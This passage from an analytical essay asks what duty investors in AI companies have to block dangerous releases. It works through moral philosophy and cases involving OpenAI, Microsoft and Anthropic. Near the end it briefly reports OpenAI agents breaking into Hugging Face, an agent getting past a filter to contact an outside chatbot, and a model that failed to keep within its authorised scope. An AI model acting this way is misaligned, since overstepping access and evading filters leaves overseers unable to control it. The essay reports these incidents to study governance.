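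No one else in the dispute is known to have proposed so large a sacrifice. The remark is hard to fault in principle, though. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The business was only a means to that end, so if it came to endanger the people it was meant to benefit, closing it could serve the purpose. In the same way, a charity for hospital patients could accept a heavy loss to keep a dangerous model off the market. A witness named Campbell made a related point at Musk's trial, accepting that commercial AI products need computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied but saying that the mission did not necessarily need it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

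Destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if it reduced the danger. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, the same people would probably have done much the same work for a company with no nonprofit board above it. Toner may have spoken before that offer. Sutskever also recalled brief talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said Toner was the most supportive director, though Marketing AI Institute reports that she disputes his account. Even after a merger, the staff could have gone to Microsoft.

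Recommending a sacrifice is also easier when other people will bear it. The independent directors owned no shares, so the financial loss would have fallen on employees and investors.

### Investors who had accepted the risk

The operating agreement for the for-profit business warned investors that they could lose all the money they put in. It put the mission above profit and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Anyone who invested on those terms will find it harder to argue that protecting the public would cost too much.

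The warning rules out most complaints against the company. An investor who agreed that the mission came first has not been wronged if the board gives up profit for the mission. The investors of November 2023 had a slightly better complaint, because the dismissal was hasty and was not directly about product safety. They could say that they had agreed to lose money for the mission, but not through the directors' carelessness. But the warning that they might lose everything made no exception for carelessness.

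An investor's duty to strangers is a separate matter, because accepting a risk does not make the loss any smaller. A climber who knows she may get frostbite is still badly hurt if she loses her fingers. Barry and Øverland hold that a rescuer need make only a moderate sacrifice, and the warning does not change how much worse off the investor would be. It does affect how much a sensible investor would have put in. A fund that invested only what it could afford to lose would hardly be ruined by the loss, while one that staked nearly everything resembles Bob, who put his savings into an uninsured Bugatti.

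The strength of an investor's objection also depends on whether it concerns lost capital or lost gains. The venture firms that spent $300 million in April bought at a valuation of $29 billion. At $86 billion, their shares would have been worth about $890 million, ignoring any dilution or limits on their profits. If OpenAI had collapsed, they would have lost the $300 million they had paid and about $590 million in gains that nobody had promised them. After such a warning, they could object with some force to losing the capital, but with very little to losing the gains.

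The warning does not cover two kinds of loss. First, it mentions capital and returns, but Microsoft was building its own products on OpenAI's models and stood to lose far more than the value of its shares. Second, the savers whose money a venture fund invests may never have seen the warning. If the fund's manager did not pass it on, they have a grievance against her, and their losses still count when she decides whether to block.

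### "If I block, they will go around me"

An investor may also argue that no sacrifice is worth making because the block won't work, which is easy to believe after the reversal at OpenAI. The investor may mean that the block will certainly fail, that it will probably fail, or that it will only hand the work to someone less careful. These claims have very different consequences for the duty to block.

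An investor has no duty to give up anything for a block that is certain to fail. Similarly, Bob need not wreck his car if the siding rejoins the main line and the train will hit the child anyway. But Bob may still have a duty to shout a warning, and the investor may likewise have to tell other owners or the authorities what the testers found.

Even if refusing to sign is certain to fail, that does not make signing right. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed what he called the *Solzhenitsyn principle*, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. An investor who accepts this principle should refuse to sign off on a dangerous release even if the company will go ahead anyway. The principle is attractive when the investor gives up little by refusing. But if refusing would wipe out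 400 workers' pensions and protect nobody, the manager would be keeping her conscience clear at the workers' expense.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a stronger reason not to sign. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person changes whether he dies, yet both plainly act wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose a company needs the consent of either of two funds to release a model, and both sign because each knows the other will. Each is right that refusing alone would have changed nothing, but together they allow the release.

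Sometimes a block is hopeless only because everyone expects everyone else to give up. David Estlund describes a similar problem in *Utopophobia* (2020). A patient will die unless one surgeon cuts and another stitches, and cutting without stitching would make the death more painful. Both surgeons go golfing, and each can truthfully say that turning up would have been pointless without the other. Sutskever testified that he signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed. That was understandable by Monday, but his signature also made resistance more hopeless for the three directors still holding out. An investor should therefore ask other investors and senior staff whether they would support a veto before deciding that one is hopeless.

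An investor can usually say only that its block will *probably* fail. This weakens its duty to block but doesn't remove it. If a patient will otherwise die, a doctor should still try a harmless treatment that works one time in five. The investor has to weigh what it would give up against the benefit that remains, which requires at least a rough estimate of the chance of a bypass.

That estimate affects the cost as well as the benefit. Bob loses his car only if the switch works. Similarly, if a company finds a legal way around a veto and releases its model on time, the fund's shares don't lose the value of the revenue from the release. So the fund can't count the full $50 million as the cost of blocking if it also insists that the release will go ahead. It may still lose the chief executive's goodwill, but that loss is separate and perhaps much smaller.

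If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft, the other investors would have held shares in a company with almost no staff while the work continued at Microsoft. An investor with good evidence that blocking a decision would make the staff leave and continue the work elsewhere has a serious case for not blocking it, since the investor would lose almost all of its investment and might protect no one.

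Companies have a reason to exaggerate this danger, because a threat to go around a block works best when nobody tests it. An investor that wants to avoid a loss also has a reason to believe the threat. If the investor gives in and the block would have held, expecting it to fail doesn't justify the decision. That expectation is an excuse only if the investor made a serious effort to find out whether the block would hold.

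If a block would only hand the work to someone less careful, blocking makes things worse, and the investor may even have a duty not to do it. The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, seem bound to tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the importance of George's deepest convictions.

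His reply is less useful to a fund because, according to Collins, an organisation's aims do not deserve the protection that a person's convictions do. A fund therefore has less reason than George to refuse for the sake of its integrity. If a veto would put an equally dangerous model into more reckless hands, the fund should probably not use it.

But George would reduce the harm by taking the job, because he would work more slowly than his replacement. A fund that simply signs does not make the model safer. It needs to show that staying involved achieves something, such as better safeguards or a later release, and it should be able to say who would take over and why they would be less careful. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff would have been more reckless at Microsoft, although they would have left behind a board whose job was to put the mission above profit.

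An investor can't use any of these arguments if it created the way around the block. Microsoft's promise of jobs to OpenAI's staff did much to make the board's position hopeless, so Microsoft could hardly have argued that supporting the board was futile. Two years later, Microsoft had to decide how to use a power it held over OpenAI.

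## Microsoft and OpenAI: what an investor did with the power to withhold consent

Microsoft has had two ways to influence what OpenAI does with its models. From 2021 it took part in a joint board that reviewed new models for safety, and in 2024 and 2025 it could stop OpenAI from changing its legal form. In both roles it had a stake in the models, because it had helped pay for them and built its own products on them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* puts Microsoft's investments at more than $13 billion, including $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

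### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The joint body was called the Deployment Safety Board. In a paper for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff recorded how they had looked for risks and reduced them, and the board then reviewed the model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through this process. Microsoft ran a separate safety review of its own products afterwards. Microsoft described what the board examined, but not what happened if one company wanted to go ahead and the board objected.

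In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, though it resembled conversations that users elsewhere had with Bing's new chatbot three months later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a more serious account in a 2024 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald carried. He said Microsoft had been testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had been told that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. In the same report, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used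 GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and said a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

Microsoft has since changed its account. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New Yorker and reports that, after the investigation was published, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. According to the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft reportedly confirmed which model it used, but not that it lacked approval. The evidence that it lacked approval comes mainly from people who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board, and some of them may be repeating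 what the others told them.

The board sometimes withheld its approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one. But a board can stop a release only if the companies submit it for review and accept the decision. Mira Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Microsoft, for its part, reportedly put the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing despite OpenAI's warnings about the risks (Business Standard, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*).

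If these accounts are right, it was the investor that got around a safety check, and it could do so because it already had the model. A company can't protect the public by holding back a release if a partner has its own copy of the model and its own customers.

Waiting for the board would have required little of Microsoft, perhaps a few weeks' delay to a limited test. The danger was also small, since the worst known result was a rude chatbot. Even so, nobody who defends a limit on required sacrifice sets it so low that a company could skip a safety review to save a few weeks.

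### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature

Before October 2025, OpenAI's investors held rights to a share of its profits instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI had capped those profits, originally at 100 times the amount invested, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. To replace these rights with ordinary shares, OpenAI needed the holders' agreement. Microsoft was the largest holder and also had a contract that gave it access to OpenAI's technology. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, names Microsoft as one of the parties able to block the restructuring. The others were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, because both supervise charities.

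The talks with Microsoft took about a year. By October 2024, newspapers were reporting that both companies had hired banks to advise them on how large a stake Microsoft should get. The companies signed a non-binding outline in September 2025 and the final agreement on 28 October. Relations had grown tense before the outline was signed. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was ready to walk away and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. An investor that holds out for safety terms should expect similar threats.

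Delay could cost OpenAI money because it had promised another investor that it would restructure. In spring 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Obsolete reports that SoftBank had approved its remaining $22.5 billion by the time Microsoft signed.

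A refusal by Microsoft might therefore have deprived OpenAI of about $20 billion in cash. OpenAI would have kept the shares it would otherwise have given in return, so its loss would have been whatever it could not build without the money, plus any damage if other investors were scared off. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had already stayed away because a nonprofit controlled it. Obsolete is sceptical that OpenAI needed the change to keep raising money, and quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds.

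Whatever its size, the loss would have fallen mainly on OpenAI. Microsoft would have suffered too, as a major owner, but its contract still had years to run. As December approached, OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature more, so Microsoft could ask for more in return. An investor in this position has enough leverage to make demands.

### What Microsoft obtained

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* sets out the main terms. Microsoft received 27 per cent of the new company, worth $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would also reportedly keep receiving about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue until an independent expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's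 computing power.

Microsoft already had a claim to a large part of OpenAI's profits, so the $135 billion was not a payment for consent. Microsoft's gain on AGI is clearer. Under the old contract, it would have lost access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Under the new one, it keeps access after that point, and OpenAI's declaration counts only if the panel confirms it.

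*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, notes that the old contract left OpenAI free not to sell AGI if keeping it off the market was best for humanity. That freedom protected the public less once Microsoft had a right to the technology.

Microsoft does not seem to have used its position to make releases safer. The list of terms in ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* mentions safety only once, where it says that Microsoft's rights include models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain what these guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. The expert panel protects Microsoft from losing access and income if AGI is declared early, but it has no power to stop a dangerous model. Microsoft may have raised safety in private,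 but the announced terms give no one a new power to halt a release.

According to Tech Brew, which draws on The New Yorker's investigation, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had one main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. He wanted OpenAI's charter to promise that the company would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and would help that rival instead. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival. An investor can use a blocking right to stop a safety measure as easily as a dangerous release, so giving investors more vetoes does not always make the public safer.

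### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general had no financial stake in OpenAI. They agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for twenty requirements, several of which directly concern safety. OpenAI's nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the directors of the new public benefit corporation must consider only the mission. This is much stricter than the usual rule, which requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the mission against shareholders' profits.

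These requirements have weaknesses. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but every other member of that board was also a director of the company when the deal closed. Not For Private Gain points out that an unpublished document from 2024 apparently defines some of the committee's powers. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed. The committee may therefore hesitate to use its power to stop a dangerous model.

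The two officials had an easier choice than an investor does, because protecting charitable assets is their job and they had no returns to lose. They did face pressure, as OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. But OpenAI accepted the requirements and completed the restructuring. Since OpenAI agreed to some serious safety terms that same month, Microsoft could not have said that it never would.

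In its defence, Microsoft could reasonably leave safety to the officials responsible for it. Under the Kew Gardens principle, a duty to help is strongest when nobody else will act, and here two public authorities were already acting. If Microsoft had demanded a term that repeated the authorities' own, it would have added little except a second party able to enforce it.

Their requirements have a gap, however, that Microsoft was well placed to close. The committee oversees OpenAI's business and the affiliates it controls, and Microsoft is not one of them. If the committee halts a model that Microsoft already has access to, the announced terms do not make clear whether Microsoft could still put it into its own products. Microsoft reportedly put a model into its products in India without the joint board's approval. It could have promised not to use any model that the committee had halted, and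 would have lost money by this only when the committee judged a model too dangerous to release.

Microsoft may also have gained a new way to protect the committee's work. Shareholders can remove directors of the new company by a two-thirds vote, although they may remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. In October 2025 the nonprofit held 26 per cent, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors about 47 per cent. If votes were proportional to those stakes, the employees and other investors would have needed Microsoft's support to remove a cautious director against the nonprofit's wishes. Microsoft could have kept the director in place by refusing that support, and would probably have lost only some goodwill among the other shareholders.

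### The all-or-nothing problem

Microsoft might answer that it had no duty to delay the restructuring for the public's sake, because a long dispute could have damaged its most important partnership. Even if that is true, Microsoft did hold out for about a year to get better commercial terms. A puzzle from moral philosophy helps show why this matters.

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagines two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both. The rubble will crush your arms whether you save one or both.

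Most people think that you may do nothing, because losing both arms is too much to ask. They also think it would be wrong to save only one child, since you could have saved the other without losing anything more. Together, these judgements seem to imply that someone who won't save both children should let both die. That can't be right, because it is plainly better that one child lives.

Horton's solution is that you may do nothing only if you are unwilling to make the sacrifice. If you would give up your arms to save one child, you can't use their loss as a reason not to save two. You ought to save both, and walking away would also be wrong. Someone who is unwilling to lose her arms for either child may still do nothing. The philosopher Theron Pummer has made a similar argument about charity. A person may be free not to give, but if she does give, she may have to choose the charity that does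 much more good with the same money.

Horton does not discuss investors, but his reasoning extends to them. An investor may be free to sign at once if withholding consent would harm it too much. But if it withholds consent anyway to win cheaper computing or a larger stake, it can no longer cite that harm as its reason for not asking for safety terms. By the time Microsoft signed, it had accepted a year of delay and a strained partnership, so those harms can't explain why the agreement contained so little about safety.

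Horton's rescuer gives up her arms for a child, whereas Microsoft held out for its own benefit. But the reason for accepting a sacrifice or risk doesn't seem to matter here. Suppose a man runs into a burning house to fetch a suitcase that holds his savings. Perhaps he had no duty to risk the fire for a stranger. But if he finds a child beside the suitcase and can easily carry both, he must bring out the child. He can't object that the fire is too dangerous, because he has already chosen to risk it for his savings.

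If he can carry only one, he has to leave the suitcase to save the child, and the question becomes whether losing his savings is too much to ask. The risk of the fire no longer affects the answer, because he takes that risk whichever he carries out. His choice is close to Bob's choice between his Bugatti and the child on the track.

### Each added demand has its own cost

In Horton's example, saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice. A negotiator would object that adding a safety term usually requires a small one, even when the talks are already under way. OpenAI might have wanted something in exchange, such as a smaller commitment to Microsoft's cloud. Another demand might also have pushed the talks past SoftBank's deadline or caused them to collapse.

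This objection is correct within its limits, but it changes the sum that an investor may cite. Suppose a year of talks costs an investor $500 million. Demanding a safety term would add a month, costing $20 million, and an extra 1 per cent chance of losing a deal worth $10 billion to the investor, an expected loss of $100 million. The demand therefore costs about $120 million. The investor may weigh that amount against the harm the term would prevent, but it may not include the $500 million, which it has chosen to spend for its own purposes.

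How much more an investor must give up also depends on what it asks for. If Microsoft had demanded a veto over every new model, OpenAI would probably have resisted hard, and competition authorities might have disliked giving a rival so much control over OpenAI. The demand could have endangered the whole agreement. But OpenAI would have had little reason to resist a promise by Microsoft not to deploy models that the safety committee had halted. It also would have conceded little by letting Microsoft enforce requirements it had already accepted from the attorneys general. Microsoft would have had to show that even these modest terms required it to give up too much, which would be difficult for a company that had just secured $250 billion in business.

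This reasoning would discourage few investors from bargaining, even though it requires an investor that holds out for money to ask for safety as well. An investor could avoid that duty by signing on the first day, but it would then give up the commercial terms too. An investor that signed at once because it could not withstand a dispute would also have a better excuse than Microsoft's.

Microsoft was still probably justified in consenting to the restructuring. The final version left the nonprofit with weaker control than before, but it was much better than the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have turned to charitable work in fields such as health and education. A refusal might have left OpenAI short of money without making its models any safer. It is harder to defend what Microsoft apparently left out of the deal.

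### The partnership in 2026

The companies changed their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through other cloud providers. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not anyone declares that AGI has arrived. Microsoft gave up some of its protection from competitors within six months of confirming it. It presumably got something in return, but the concession makes it harder to believe that every commercial term of the 2025 agreement was too valuable to trade for a safety term.

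Elon Musk's lawsuit showed that helping a company change its structure can be risky too. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, which means helping OpenAI misuse what donors had given for a charitable purpose. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Nadella testified that Musk had never contacted him with concerns about Microsoft's investments. He also said that he did not regard them as donations, although OpenAI had advised its investors to see them that way, and that the partnership had been partly commercial from the beginning.

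The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict also ended the claim against Microsoft, but it did not settle whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its charitable purpose. Musk had demanded more than Microsoft's entire stake was worth in October. An investor that considers the legal risks of blocking a decision should also consider the risks of approving it.

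Microsoft now says it favours caution. In September 2026, after Amodei called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced models, Nadella supported "deliberate pacing" to give developers time to get alignment right, that is, to make AI systems do what people intend. Asianet Newsable reports that he also called for broad access to AI models and argued that a handful of companies should not control the industry.

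His statement does not commit Microsoft to giving anything up. Broad access suits Microsoft, which sells many developers' models through its cloud, and it could make a dangerous model harder to contain. Slower development would cost Microsoft more, because OpenAI might then buy less of the computing power it has promised to pay for. Microsoft's support for pacing will be more convincing if it accepts that loss without pressing OpenAI to speed up. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in 2026 gave its investors a reason to start estimating how much slower development would cost them.

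## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: what holding back cost their investors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back in 2026 in ways that could have cost their investors money. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI model, Claude, without restrictions, and in November it delayed training a new model. OpenAI paused some of its training, shelved a release and put off its stock market listing. The companies' leaders made these decisions without any investor forcing them through a veto, and the investors had to accept the results.

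### Who can block a decision at Anthropic

Anthropic published the prospectus for its listing in October 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Their holders will never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many Class A shares the company issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent and belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can block a merger that needs a majority of shareholders' votes. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three.

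Another single share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to be independent experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust has no claim on profits, but it elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

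Shareholders don't normally vote on model releases, so neither special share works like the consent right in the opening example. To stop a release, the trust would have to find directors willing to overrule the managers, and the model might already be on sale by then. The founders can act faster, mainly because several of them run the company.

Google and Amazon have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes. If either company sells its shares, they turn into Class A shares, which give the buyer votes. Even then, the founders could outvote all Class A holders combined.

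The founders' voting power does not depend on how much they stand to lose. Financial Express puts Dario Amodei's holding after the listing at about 237 million shares, or 3.2 per cent of Class A. At the price on 30 November, a decision that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost him about $250 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so he would bear about $50 million of that loss and charities would bear the rest.

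The other shareholders would together lose far more. But Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that its leaders might make decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests and lower the value of their shares. Anyone who bought after that warning has little reason to complain if the company gives up profit for safety. The same is true of the investors whom OpenAI had advised to think of their money as a donation.

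### Investors that took no vote

Google and Amazon have no veto, so nobody can ask them to bear the cost of using one. But lacking a veto does not by itself lower their cost limit. Suppose Bob had let the railway remove the switch beside his Bugatti a year before the runaway train. He could no longer save the child by wrecking his car, so he would not have to lose it. But if he could save her by giving up something else worth as much, he would have no better reason to refuse than before.

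An investor without a vote can still object in private or in public, or refuse to invest more. It gives up little by objecting in private. By refusing to invest more, it could miss a large gain if the shares later rise. Google faced that choice in November, when it was among the buyers in a private sale of shares alongside the listing. An investor that helped pay for a dangerous model has to consider these steps even without a vote.

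Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with computing. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic must pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion, whether or not it uses what it has ordered. The two investors could not cut off that computing without breaking their contracts, but they could protest by declining to sell Anthropic additional capacity, which would cost them much more than sending a letter to the board.

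An investor may have good reasons to go without a vote. Competition authorities tend to distrust large technology companies that control their rivals. A vote can also obstruct a safety measure, as Microsoft's reported veto over OpenAI's mergers did. If Amazon thought the founders would be more careful than its own managers, leaving the founders the votes was a sensible way to protect the public, but that would be a poor excuse if Amazon later pressed them to be less careful.

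### The Pentagon's demand

A conflict with the American government in early 2026 tested how Anthropic's investors would behave. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI would kill without a person making the decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

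Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers, which would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept and said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

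Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed a formal designation on 3 March.

The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She noted that, the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the Pentagon suspected the company of sabotage.

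The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the court declined to suspend the second designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds restrictions into its model might later add one that blocked a military task.

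The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not ruled on the request, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree.

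### What the investors did, and what they lost

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Defence Secretary Hegseth while Hegseth was threatening Anthropic. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Other investors also kept quiet in public, and one told Semafor that speaking up might make things worse.

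The investors were more active in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives, and that some investors called contacts in the Trump administration to calm the dispute. Several were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person described the trouble as "an ego and diplomacy problem". An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, both major backers of Anthropic, sent a letter expressing concern about the designation but did not name the company.

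The investors wanted a settlement, which could have meant a more polite tone or different contract language. Reuters does not report that any of them asked Anthropic to permit mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some thought Amodei could no longer be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic for its stance. The net cost of refusing is therefore what Anthropic lost by refusing minus what it would have lost by agreeing. For example, if refusing cost $3 billion in sales and agreeing would have driven away staff and customers worth $1 billion, the net cost was $2 billion.

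The two-year, $200 million contract was worth at most $100 million a year, only about half of one per cent of the $19 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in early March. Fortune (2026) reports that investors disagreed about how much damage the wider dispute could do.

Most of the possible damage came from the retaliation. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the restrictions stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The losses Lin could describe were much smaller, because her March order had limited the effects. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, though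 this does not mean they cancelled their contracts.

CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that by October Anthropic was saying the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is the company's own figure, and a large loss helps its case in court. Its revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the dispute did not cripple Anthropic, but revenue might have grown faster without it.

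If Lin is right that the government acted unlawfully, Murphy would say that Anthropic had no duty to bear most of this loss, but Barry and Øverland would disagree. Anthropic accepted the risk anyway, so its investors can hardly argue in future that a company must always give in when a customer threatens to retaliate.

It is less clear whether the refusal protected anyone. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, but Amodei told his staff the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got around Anthropic's refusal within hours by changing supplier. If OpenAI's limits hold, the public is protected anyway, and Anthropic lost a lot over a disagreement about wording. Anthropic had at least never claimed it could stop the Pentagon, and it had offered to help it move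 to another supplier.

### OpenAI's pauses and its fundraising

OpenAI began to hold back after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 12 September, Sam Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

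Later that month the Press Trust of India reported a wider pause. OpenAI had stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and had also suspended other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

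The next day, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. An investor who wants to block a dangerous release could point out that OpenAI was seeking a valuation almost two thirds higher even though it had paused training twice and shelved a model.

But $1.4 trillion was only what OpenAI hoped for, and by mid-November it was still looking for the money. Much had also changed since March besides the pauses, including the release of GPT-6 Astra and a large rise in reported revenue. OpenAI might have been able to ask for even more if it had kept training. The figure is evidence, at most, that OpenAI's leaders did not expect a few weeks of restraint to frighten off investors.

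The delayed listing hurt shareholders in a different way. They kept their shares but had no easy way to sell them for several months. A large fund can usually wait, but waiting may be much harder for an employee who has most of her savings in OpenAI shares and a house to buy. She also bears the risk that the price will fall before she can sell.

### Anthropic's delay and one day's share price

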